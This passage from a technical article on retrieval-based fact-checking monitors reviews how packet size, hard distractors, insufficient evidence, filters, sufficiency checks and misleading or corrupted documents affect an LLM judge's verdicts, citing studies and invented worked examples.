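A monitor can sort passages by reranker score, which puts the passage most likely to be the evidence in a favorable place. When many passages come from one long document, a different order may work better. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) reports an answer score of 44.4 with 128 passages in their original order, compared with 38.4 when they were sorted by similarity. With eight passages, the order made little difference, so sorting by score seems good enough for a small packet.

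### Current judges

Most of the experiments above used models that are now old. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew longer, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieval, so it has an interest in short contexts, but the finding agrees with the academic work. Newer models have solved at least the simpler part of the problem. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with up to a million, on a test where the model has to pick out the right one of eight similar items in a long text.

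Comparing many items in a long context is a different task from finding one. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models lists of words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for a run of five consecutive words with some property, such as being in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions. Their accuracy fell sharply when the list also held eight near-misses, each with a single pair out of order. Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the near-misses were scattered through the list or grouped together.

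In another variation, Jain and Velingker asked for *all* the runs with a property rather than any one. Each list still contained exactly one such run, so the right answer was the same, but most models did considerably worse (Opus did better). This bears directly on abstention, because a judge can support a claim after finding one good passage, but to return "not enough information" it has to establish that no passage in the packet settles the claim. That is the harder kind of task, and its difficulty increases with the length of the packet.

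None of these studies tested the newest models on fact-checking with realistic evidence packets. Length alone is probably a minor problem for a strong 2026 judge when the packet is a few thousand tokens. It remains a serious problem for the small, cheap models that many operators would choose to check dozens of claims per answer.

### Choosing the number of passages

The number of passages in the packet, k, pulls accuracy in two directions. Let R(k) be the share of claims for which the first k passages contain a complete evidence set, and J(k) the share of those claims that the judge gets right. R(k) merges the first two factors in the chain from corpus to verdict, which becomes

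P(evidence guides a correct verdict) = R(k) × J(k).

R(k) can only rise with k, while J(k) tends to fall. The invented numbers below show a monitor before and after its corpus grows. Only distractors are added, and the judge stays the same.

| k | J(k) | R(k), small corpus | Product | R(k), large corpus | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
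| 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The best number of passages, k, is 10 in the small corpus and 20 in the large one. Moving from 10 to 20 passages helps if recall grows by a larger factor than the judge's accuracy shrinks. The judge's accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.82, a factor of 1.06. In the small corpus, recall rises from 0.88 to 0.91, a factor of only 1.03, because the first ten passages already contain most of the evidence. In the large corpus, recall rises from 0.72 to 0.81, a factor of 1.13.

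However, adjusting k recovers little of the loss. With k at 10, corpus growth cuts the product from 0.77 to 0.63. Raising k to 20 recovers about 4 of those 14 points. A reranker that put more of the evidence in the first five places would help more.

The best k doesn't have to rise, either. The example assumes that the extra passages are no more harmful in the large corpus than in the small one. If growth adds passages that resemble the evidence more closely, J(k) falls faster as k rises. Suppose J(k) is 0.83 at five passages, 0.76 at ten and 0.66 at twenty. The products in the large corpus are then 0.51, 0.55 and 0.53, and the best k is back at 10.

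Operators can measure both curves on a set of claims with known evidence, but the results can make large packets look too good for two reasons. First, claims whose evidence only turns up at rank 15 are probably harder to judge than those whose evidence ranks first, so a J(k) measured on easy claims is too favorable to large packets. Second, the product leaves out claims for which the corpus holds no evidence, where extra passages can only do harm. If each irrelevant passage had an independent 0.5% chance of leading the judge to mark such a claim as supported, eight passages would produce a false pass 4% of the time and forty would produce one 18% of the time. A monitor meant to catch invented details should therefore use a smaller k than the table suggests.

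In question answering, *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of passages (k) grew, if the retriever was strong. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped only slightly. A plausible reason is that a weak retriever leaves more evidence further down the list, as a larger corpus does. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) compared neighboring values of k from 1 to 40 and found few significant differences beyond 10. The best context length also depends on the model that reads the passages. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* found it to be 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B on both of its tests, and 32,000 or 48,000 for the 70B version. An operator who changes the monitor's judge model should therefore choose k again.

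### Selecting evidence within a token budget

A single k for every claim is wasteful. One passage settles a date of birth, while the claim about Acme's founder needs three. Several methods therefore build each packet separately. They look for a set of passages E that is as useful as possible while its total length stays within a budget B:

Σ ℓ(c) ≤ B, summed over the passages c in E,

where ℓ(c) is the length of passage c in tokens.

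*AdaGATE* (Guo, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes three earlier methods for selecting passages, each with a different criterion for usefulness. Adaptive-k sorts passages by similarity and cuts the list at the largest drop in score. AdaGReS weighs relevance against repetition within a token budget. SEAL-RAG keeps a list of the facts found so far, searches for what is missing, and replaces weak passages instead of adding more.

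AdaGATE combines these ideas. A language model lists the facts in the current packet and the gaps that remain, and each candidate passage c gets the score

S(c) = λ₁·GapCov + λ₂·Corr + λ₃·Nov − λ₄·Red + λ₅·Rel.

GapCov is high if the passage fills a gap, Corr is high if it supports a fact that is still uncertain, and Nov is high if it adds new names or relations. Red measures the passage's similarity to passages already in the packet, Rel measures its relevance to the original question, and the λs are weights. For example, once the packet contains "Mira founded Acme" and "Mira was born in Alder", one gap is which country Alder is in. "Alder is a city in France" then scores well despite its low relevance to the claim, and a second page about Mira founding Acme loses points for repetition.

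The program next finds the largest drop in the sorted scores and considers the passages before it plus the next two. With scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.36, the largest drop comes after the third passage, so it considers the first five. It adds them in order of score until the budget runs out. It can then run new searches to fill the remaining gaps, so part of any improvement comes from repeated searching rather than selection.

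Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 200 questions that each need two Wikipedia paragraphs. Adaptive-k sent the answering model, GPT-4o mini, 8.6 passages on average, or 1,116 tokens. It found 82% of the relevant documents, but only 28% of what it sent was relevant. AdaGATE sent about three passages, or 360 tokens, and had the best balance of precision and recall. Yet the model answered the most questions correctly, 69%, with Adaptive-k. A score that balances precision and recall penalizes an unnecessary passage about as heavily as a missing one, but GPT-4o mini could evidently handle half a dozen unnecessary passages.

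Guo and colleagues' version of SEAL-RAG sent the answering model one passage on average and found only 42% of the relevant documents, but with more rounds of repair it answered 68.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 questions, that is statistically indistinguishable from Adaptive-k's result. The answering model presumably already knew many of the missing facts or could guess them. A judge that had only one passage and could not rely on prior knowledge or guesses would be unable to verify a claim like the one about Acme.

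When the team added reworded copies of the relevant passages, the accuracy of a plain top-three search fell from 58.5% to 47.5%, as copies displaced passages it needed. AdaGATE's packets shrank to about 220 tokens, and its balance of precision and recall improved. Adaptive-k's accuracy rose to 72.5%, but it used 1,592 tokens per question. The copies were all faithful to the originals, so a long packet full of them did not harm the model's answers.

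## Distracting passages and insufficient evidence

Irrelevant text can lower a judge's accuracy just by making the packet longer. Passages in a real packet add a second problem because they were retrieved for their resemblance to the claim. A *distractor* is a passage that doesn't settle the claim, and a *hard distractor* is one on the same subject as the claim. Random passages are almost never hard distractors.

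A distractor's effect on the verdict depends on whether the packet also holds a complete evidence set. Suppose the claim is that Acme's founder was born in France. The packet contains all three texts that the judge needs (Mira founded Acme; Mira was born in Alder; Alder is a city in France) and a news story about "Acme's chief executive, who was born in Leeds". The right verdict is "supported", but a judge that confuses the chief executive with the founder will return "refuted", a false alarm.

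Now suppose the search misses the text about Mira's birth and returns "Mira opened Acme's first workshop in Alder" instead. The right verdict is then "not enough information", because the packet would be the same if Mira had been born in Geneva and the claim were false. A judge might still answer "supported" because the packet connects Acme, Mira, Alder and France.

### Distractors beside complete evidence

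Sauchuk and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Relevance in Natural Language Processing Tasks*, showed that irrelevant search results cause errors in the model that reasons over them. A later paper on retrieval for fact-checking cites this work for a 27% drop in the accuracy of the judge's labels on FEVER when distractors are added. This figure doesn't measure how often a search of a larger corpus would return such distractors. The later paper's wording, that distractors "can cause" the drop, also suggests a bad case rather than an average. It is unclear whether the 27% is in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. A judge that started at 80% would fall to 53% in the first case and 58% in the second.

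Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, ran a similar test on question answering. They gave small language models 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Llama 2 7B answered 56% correctly with that passage alone. Adding one hard distractor lowered this to 46% or 43%, depending on which passage came first, and adding 18 lowered it to between 18% and 38%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these drops almost exactly, but they used the original prompt and output limit for this part of their study. Both settings distorted another result, so the drops may be a poor guide to how current judges behave.

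A more careful measurement comes from Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*. They show a model one question q and one passage p that doesn't answer it, and tell the model to abstain if the passage contains no answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(model abstains | q, p).

For a monitor, q would be a claim, and DE would be the chance that the judge returns "supported" or "refuted" on a passage that doesn't settle the claim. Calculating DE takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't write an answer. A flaw in the score is that the model may answer from memory rather than because of the passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to rank passages for the same question, since memory should affect all of them about equally.

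They then added distractors to packets that did contain the answer. Weak distractors scored below 0.2 and hard ones above 0.8. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with the evidence alone, then the points lost when a distractor was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Evidence alone | Lost to a weak distractor | Lost to a hard distractor |
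|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Even the 70-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points to a single hard distractor. A passage's score, measured without evidence, therefore predicts how much harm the passage does when evidence is present.

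One of the questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A hard distractor, which a language model wrote for the test, says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Fact-checking articles often have the same form as this distractor, since they have to repeat a false claim to correct it, and a weak judge could easily count one as support for the claim.

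Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage, because different models rank passages in much the same order. The size of the effect still varies widely between models. The passage about the misconception scored 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B and 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. A stronger judge therefore helps, but adding a second judge of similar strength as a cross-check may help less than hoped, since both will tend to err on the same passages.

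### Better searches return harder distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also measured the distracting effect at each rank of the search results, leaving out the passages that contained the answer. The effect was greatest at the top and declined down the list. Adding a reranker increased it further in the first few places. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage that both a dense search and a reranker rank highly must closely resemble an answer.

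Training the retriever on hard negatives doesn't remove the problem either. Cuconasu and colleagues found that one distractor from ADORE, a retriever trained this way, lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 41%, compared with 43% for one from their usual retriever. Such training puts the evidence in the packet more often, which probably raises accuracy by far more than two points, but the irrelevant passages that remain are more distracting.

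Corpus growth has a similar effect without the benefit, since the distractors that reach the packet resemble the claim more and more closely.

Retrieving more passages can lower accuracy even while recall improves. In *ReFilter*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave several models increasing numbers of retrieved passages. The share of questions with the right evidence among those passages kept rising, but accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the drop to the irrelevant, redundant and conflicting text that a longer list brings in along with the evidence. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of input length, which also grows with the number of passages.

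### Random passages

*The Power of Noise* is best known for a different finding, that random passages seemed to help. Placing 14 random Wikipedia passages before the right one raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%. When Cuconasu and colleagues added random passages to the results of an ordinary search, the relative gain in accuracy reached 35% (from 19% to 25%). Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. The team suspected that the extra text stopped the model's attention from collapsing onto a few words. The entropy of the attention (how widely it spreads over the text) roughly tripled when they added random documents to the right one, but they said they could not yet explain the effect definitively.

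Mazuryk and colleagues traced the accuracy gain from random passages to the original experiment's setup. The prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if the documents held no answer, and the software cut off every answer after 15 tokens. Chat models also received the text without the formatting used in their training. Under these conditions, Llama 3 answered only 15% of questions correctly when given the right passage alone, and 74% of its outputs contained a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction. Random passages made this malfunction rarer, so accuracy rose to 69% with 12 of them.

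Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and dropped the length instruction and the "NO-RES" option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes, always with the correct passage next to the question.

| Model | Original prompt, evidence alone | Original prompt, 14 random passages added | Revised prompt, evidence alone | Revised prompt, 14 random passages added |
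|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, random passages helped none of the five models. With a second revised prompt, they helped only Qwen2.5, by about two points. The benefit came mostly from how the experiment ran the models, so it is not a reason to add random text to a monitor's packet.

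The harm was also small. Fourteen random passages lowered these models' scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points, whereas one hard distractor lowered the scores of the models that Amiraz and colleagues tested by about 6 to 12 points. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, but both tested small open models on questions from the same dataset, and the gap is large.

Developers still often use random documents to show that a system is robust to noise. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) tested a system that retrieves five documents per query, mixing in random ones until they made up about 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. Answer quality fell only marginally. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) added 20% and 50% random documents to a search for facts about fairly obscure subjects. At 50%, an ordinary Llama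 3 8B system lost 12.8 points and theirs lost 5.7.

The loss of 12.8 points shows that random documents aren't always harmless. If they replaced retrieved documents, some of the loss may come from missing evidence rather than distraction. FIDES compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text, and strengthens the text's influence where the two conflict. Random documents cause little conflict, so the model falls back on its memory. That is reasonable in a system that answers questions, but a monitor that falls back on memory is no longer checking the claim against the corpus. Yu and colleagues state that their method neither filters noisy retrieval nor checks whether the retrieved text is true.

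Even a perfect result on a noise-injection test would be little evidence of how a monitor handles a growing corpus. These tests add typical irrelevant documents, whereas growth fills the packet with the highest-scoring irrelevant ones, which in Robertson's simulation could outscore the average relevant document. At 70% noise, the packet for a claim about Acme might include eleven or twelve passages on topics such as cricket and medieval popes, which almost any judge can ignore. A more informative test would add the highest-ranked passages that don't settle the claim.

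### When the packet can't settle the claim

Such a test should also include packets with no complete evidence set. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context for a question as sufficient if and only if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. For a monitor, a packet is sufficient if it contains a complete evidence set for or against the claim.

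Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. "Ali lives in Paris" is highly relevant to the question of which country Ali lives in, but not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. Joren and colleagues allow a model to combine facts from several passages, but not to add a connection that the context lacks. A context that contradicts itself is also insufficient unless it gives a way to resolve the contradiction.

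The definition does not require the context to be true. A page that falsely states Mira was born in Geneva is still sufficient to refute the claim about Acme's founder (documents that assert falsehoods are a separate problem). This is deliberate, because in real use a program has to assess sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

Insufficient contexts are common even in standard tests. An automated rater labeled 55% of the contexts insufficient in Musique, a set of questions that each require two to four facts. Allowing 10,000 tokens of retrieved text instead of 6,000 made essentially no difference to the share of sufficient contexts in any of the three datasets.

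The strongest models in the study (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) usually answered well when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, though leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Some of these correct answers came from memory, but many remained after the team removed questions that a model could answer without documents. Partial context can evidently narrow the options enough for a good guess.

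A good guess counts as a success in question answering, but in a monitor it is a verdict without support in the packet, and a user who opens the cited passage won't find the proof there. Guesses are also least reliable for the claims that most need checking. If a language model invented a plausible birthplace for Acme's founder, a judge with similar training may find it plausible too.

### Why topical overlap leads to false passes

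A judge that can't find proof may rely on a cue that usually accompanies it, such as how many names and words the claim and the packet share. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) showed in *SURE-RAG* how strong this cue can be in training data. They first built a test from SciFact by removing or replacing the evidence for each claim, and a simple classifier that measured only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high on it as their own verifier. A judge trained on such data could do very well by learning to compare words and ignoring what the sentences assert.

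The cue fails on hard distractors because the search retrieved them for their overlap. It also puts false claims at a particular disadvantage, because they often name the wrong person or place and the search retrieves passages about that name, as with the claim about Kauai and Fiji. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) reports that a standard document search missed the evidence for 147 refutable claims but only 82 supportable ones in the *FEVER* development set, which contains equal numbers of both. False claims therefore end up with insufficient packets more often than true ones.

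Let s be the chance that a false claim's packet contains a complete set of refuting evidence. Let e be the chance that the judge returns "supported" despite that evidence, and f the chance that it does so when the packet is insufficient. Then

P(false pass) = s·e + (1 − s)·f.

The following values are invented.

| Situation | s | e | f | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small corpus | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 6.5% |
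| Larger corpus, same kind of distractors | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 9.5% |
| Larger corpus, harder distractors | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 15.5% |
| No document addresses the claim | 0 | – | 0.4 | 40% |

In the third row, corpus growth has more than doubled the rate of false passes, although the judge performs just as well as before when it has the evidence. Growth lowers s by pushing evidence out of the packet, and raises f by replacing it with text that looks more like evidence. A developer who tests the judge only on packets with complete evidence would measure e and miss both changes. The last row applies to invented details that no document mentions.

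Judges also make these errors on true claims, where they are easier to miss. If a judge wrongly treats an insufficient packet as support for a true claim, a benchmark that checks only labels will usually count the verdict as correct. This raises a lenient judge's score on true claims, so a test set with mostly true claims will make it look better than a careful judge, even though the same leniency leads it to accept false claims.

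### Judging the packet as a whole

Many verifiers score each passage separately and combine the scores. This can't work reliably for the claim about Acme, because none of the three necessary texts supports it alone. A verifier that requires full proof from a single passage will never pass the claim, while one that accepts partial support may pass it after finding only the text about who founded Acme. Pavlíček and colleagues' rule that "supported" requires at least one supporting passage catches packets with no support, but by itself it doesn't catch a packet with only one of the three necessary texts.

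Qiu and colleagues built a second test to measure this, using questions from HotpotQA, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles. They turned 900 questions into 4,026 examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and a set of passages. The table illustrates the five kinds of example with the claim about Acme. The last column gives the average fall in the verifier's probability of "supported", compared with the original answer with full evidence.

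| Evidence | Illustration | Right verdict | Fall in P(supported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All three texts, plus distractors | Supported | – |
| Partial | The text about Mira's birth is missing | Insufficient | 0.42 |
| Related but insufficient | Mira's workshop in Alder; other founders born in France | Insufficient | 0.77 |
| Irrelevant | Distractors only | Insufficient | 0.80 |
| Refuting | All three texts, but the claim says "Belgium" | Refuted | 0.74 |

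Partial evidence was the hardest to tell apart from full evidence. The verifier gave the full packet a higher probability of support in every such comparison, but by a much smaller margin. This is worrying for a growing corpus, where a search that has to find several passages will often find all but one.

The verifier starts with a small network, DeBERTa, that gives each passage a probability of supporting the answer, refuting it or doing neither. Taking the highest or the average of these probabilities across passages is simple, but both methods can miss problems. If one passage out of eight gets a support probability of 0.8 and the rest get 0.1, the highest value is 0.8 whether or not the packet lacks a necessary fact. If one passage refutes the answer with probability 0.96 and the other seven are neutral, the average probability of refutation is only 0.12.

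SURE-RAG instead summarizes the whole packet with a few numbers, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how much the passages disagree, and how uncertain the retrieval was. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these numbers into a verdict. The results below are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one score for each of the three verdicts and then average the three scores. The maximum is 1.

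| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any passage | 0.59 |
| Word overlap only | 0.61 |
| Average score over passages | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 |
| One DeBERTa model that reads all passages together | 0.89 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.90 |

Taking the highest score did no better than counting shared words. The model that reads all the passages together nearly matched SURE-RAG, so considering the passages as a whole seems to matter more than using this particular method. Part of SURE-RAG's advantage over the simpler methods came from retrieval scores that the team derived from how they built the examples. Without those scores, SURE-RAG reached 0.84, still well above averaging.

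SURE-RAG beat GPT-4o on its own benchmark, but it had trained on thousands of passages from that benchmark, while GPT-4o had only instructions. On HaluBench, a set of more natural answers, some faithful to their documents and some not, GPT-4o scored 0.74 at detecting the unfaithful ones. SURE-RAG scored only 0.33, worse than the best of the simple combination rules at 0.49. SURE-RAG had learned to recognize the kinds of missing evidence in its own benchmark, but this did not carry over to longer, messier answers. A monitor's operator would need to test a sufficiency checker on real packets before relying on it.

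### Training the judge on noisy packets

One remedy is to train the judge on packets like the ones it will receive. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One version of the training data used the top five search results. In another, half of the packets had one relevant passage and four very distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting ones and no answer.

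On new questions from the same dataset, the second version raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy from 40.3% with no training to 49.4%, compared with 46.9% for training on ordinary results. The advantage over ordinary training came entirely from packets without the answer, where accuracy was 32.0% instead of 21.0%. On packets with the answer, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, at 59.8% instead of 62.4%.

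The gain on packets without the answer is undesirable in a monitor. The training target was always the correct answer, even when no passage contained it, so the model learned to disregard the packet and use its memory. A judge trained this way would confidently return "supported" for familiar claims. The training packets would still be useful for a monitor, but the target for those without evidence would have to be "not enough information".

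Changing the target also has drawbacks. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral with information about whether the context was sufficient, the model abstained more but gave fewer correct answers, and its rate of wrong answers was hard to reduce.

Something similar can happen without any training. Mazuryk and colleagues tested models with only the right passage, which always contained the answer, so the models never needed to abstain. Accuracy was 3 to 11 points lower with a prompt that asked for short answers and told the model to say if it was unsure than with a prompt that didn't offer that option. Qwen2.5 fell the most, from 87% to 76%. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the team thinks the invitation to abstain probably made the models too cautious.

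### Filtering out distractors

A filter removes distractors before the judge can read them. Some filters choose evidence by how useful it is to the judge rather than how similar it is to the claim. *From Relevance to Utility* (2023) trained a FEVER retriever with feedback from the verifier, and the retriever returned fewer passages with higher precision than earlier systems. ReFilter weights each token in the retrieved text, so the answering model can use one sentence of a passage and mostly ignore the rest. It scored about 2.5 points higher than the best earlier method, averaged over four question sets. Removing the weights from a small model lowered its score by 3 points. The gains are modest, and the best results came with only three passages per question.

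A filter can also remove necessary evidence. "Alder is a city in France" looks irrelevant to a claim about the founder of a drilling company, so a filter that evaluates each passage separately may well discard it. If a filter keeps each necessary passage with probability 0.95, independently, it keeps a full set of three only 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, it turns a packet with complete evidence and some distractors into one that can't settle the claim, and the best outcome is then a needless abstention.

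Filters are prone to the same errors as judges. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) tested six rerankers on three datasets. On DRUID, which consists of real claims and evidence from the web, the rerankers struggled to outperform BM25. The paper attributes many of the errors to evidence worded differently from the query. The improvements it tried helped mainly on Natural Questions, which suggests that success on a popular benchmark is weak evidence that a filter will work for fact-checking.

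In Dong and colleagues' gentler approach, a language model labels each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant, summarizes it, and extracts anything useful. The sentence about Alder could reasonably be labeled "contextual" and would then stay in the packet. The system also keeps the irrelevant documents, with their labels, as a record of fruitless searches for later steps. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered a score for answer quality from 0.64 to 0.61 on questions that need several documents.

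### A separate check for sufficiency

The third remedy adds a step that checks only whether the packet can settle the claim, and makes the monitor abstain if it can't. Joren and colleagues tested raters for this step on 115 human-labeled pairs of questions and contexts. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, was right 93% of the time. Its published error rates imply that it rejected 4 of 62 sufficient contexts and accepted 4 of 53 insufficient ones. A cheaper rater, FLAMe, was right 88% of the time. Its input limit was 1,600 tokens, so the team split longer contexts and counted a context as sufficient if any one piece was. That method would miss an evidence set whose passages were split across pieces.

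Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 claims, and 800 of the packets are sufficient. With Gemini's error rates, the check would cause about 52 needless abstentions and let through about 15 of the 200 insufficient packets. If the judge returns "supported" for 30% of insufficient packets, the check would cut these unjustified verdicts from 60 to about 5. That seems a good trade for a monitor meant to catch invented details. But the calculation assumes that the rater and the judge make mistakes independently. Since models tend to find the same passages distracting, the insufficient packets that the rater misses are probably the ones the judge is most likely to mark "supported", which would make the real number higher than 5.

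Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient also discards answers the model would have gotten right. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence in its answer, and abstained only when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the models answered. The case for using confidence is weaker for a monitor, because a confident verdict on an insufficient packet comes from memory or a guess.

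SURE-RAG's results show how sharply reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. The system passes only the highest-scoring answers, and *coverage* is the share of all answers it passes. The published figures suggest about a third of the test answers had full support. Per 100 answers, the results were roughly as follows.

| Coverage | Supported answers passed | Supported answers withheld | Unsupported answers passed |
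|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| 50% | 32 | 1 | 18 |

Raising coverage from 30% to 50% passes seven more good answers and 13 more bad ones. An operator who wants few false passes would stay near 30% and accept that the monitor withholds about a quarter of the answers it could have supported. With the simplest method, which takes the highest score of any passage, the monitor would pass nearly 10 bad answers at 30% coverage instead of 5.

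A monitor can avoid some needless abstentions by searching again. In Dong and colleagues' system, a language model reads the evidence collected so far, lists what is missing or contradictory, and writes a new query. For the claim about Acme, the gap would be Mira's place of birth, and a search for "Where was Mira born?" should find the missing sentence easily. The system repeats this up to five times and abstains if the gaps remain. On questions that need several documents, it answered 61% to 65% correctly, compared with 40% to 42% for a single search with the same model. These scores do not show how often it abstained when it should have.

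When the corpus holds no evidence, further searching increases the risk of error. Each new query brings in more passages chosen for their resemblance to the claim, and the judge may wrongly accept any of them as evidence. If the sufficiency check wrongly accepts an insufficient packet 7.5% of the time, and the rounds are independent, it will accept at least one within five rounds 32% of the time. The monitor therefore needs a stricter threshold with each additional round.

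## Unreliable, copied and outdated documents

A judge can have every passage it needs and still return the wrong verdict because one of them is false. If the only page on Mira's early life says that she was born in Geneva, a careful judge will refute the true claim that Acme's founder was born in France. Reranking and longer packets don't help, since the false page is the most relevant one in the corpus. Unlike distractors, which are off the point, the passages in this section address the claim but are wrong, slanted, out of date or copied from one another. A corpus can deteriorate in this way even if no documents are added.

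### Misleading posts about political claims

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, tested models on misleading text that people had written in ordinary online discussion. Their test, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024. The fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated the claims on a six-point scale. The team left out the intermediate ratings and reduced the rest to true and false. To build the corpus, they used GPT-4 to turn each claim into search keywords, then collected up to ten results for each claim from a Google search limited to Reddit. This gave 16,331 posts averaging 161 words.

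GPT-4 then judged each claim using one post at a time. A post counted as *supporting* if GPT-4 reached the right verdict (16% of posts), *misleading* if it reached the wrong one (11%), and *unrelated* if it found the post irrelevant (72%). A post that refutes a false claim is therefore "supporting", and a post can be "misleading" even if it would not mislead a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabeled a sample and mostly agreed with GPT-4.

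The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. In the last column, each model received only posts from the misleading class.

| Model | No retrieval | One post retrieved | Five posts retrieved | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
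| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it, although the prompt warned them that the text might be irrelevant or wrong. With an ordinary search the loss was usually between 1 and 7 points. Scores collapse in the last column partly because posts were put in that class for causing GPT-4 to fail. How often a search returns such posts matters more in practice. A search that fetched one post returned such a post for 21% of claims, and a search that fetched five returned at least one for 45%. Even so, four models did slightly better with five posts than with one, perhaps because the other posts offset the misleading ones.

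RAGuard probably overstates the harm to a monitor that can abstain. It counted any answer other than true or false as an error, even though 64% of the claims had no supporting post. The models may also have scored higher without retrieval because they had learned some of PolitiFact's published verdicts in training. The test still shows that Reddit was a worse guide to famous political claims than the models' own knowledge.

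Some of the errors look avoidable. One post about the start of the COVID pandemic seemed to contradict a true claim about 2010, and the model missed the difference in dates. In a small study with 64 claims, two people with little knowledge of politics became more accurate after reading the posts, and two experts stayed about as accurate as before. CRAG, a method designed to repair bad retrieval by scoring the retrieved documents and searching the web when the scores are low, lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 51% to 37%.

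### Documents that state the wrong answer

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) deliberately added errors to documents. A language model wrote a short reference article with the right answer for each of 14,042 exam questions, then made 12 damaged versions of every article. Each search covered only one kind of version, so quality changed while corpus size and search method stayed the same. Five models answered 700 of the questions using the top five search results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of damage, averaged over three levels of severity.

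| Model | No retrieval | Correct articles | Wrong answer substituted | Contradiction inserted | Filler added | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 100 | 75 | 89 | 99 | 95 |
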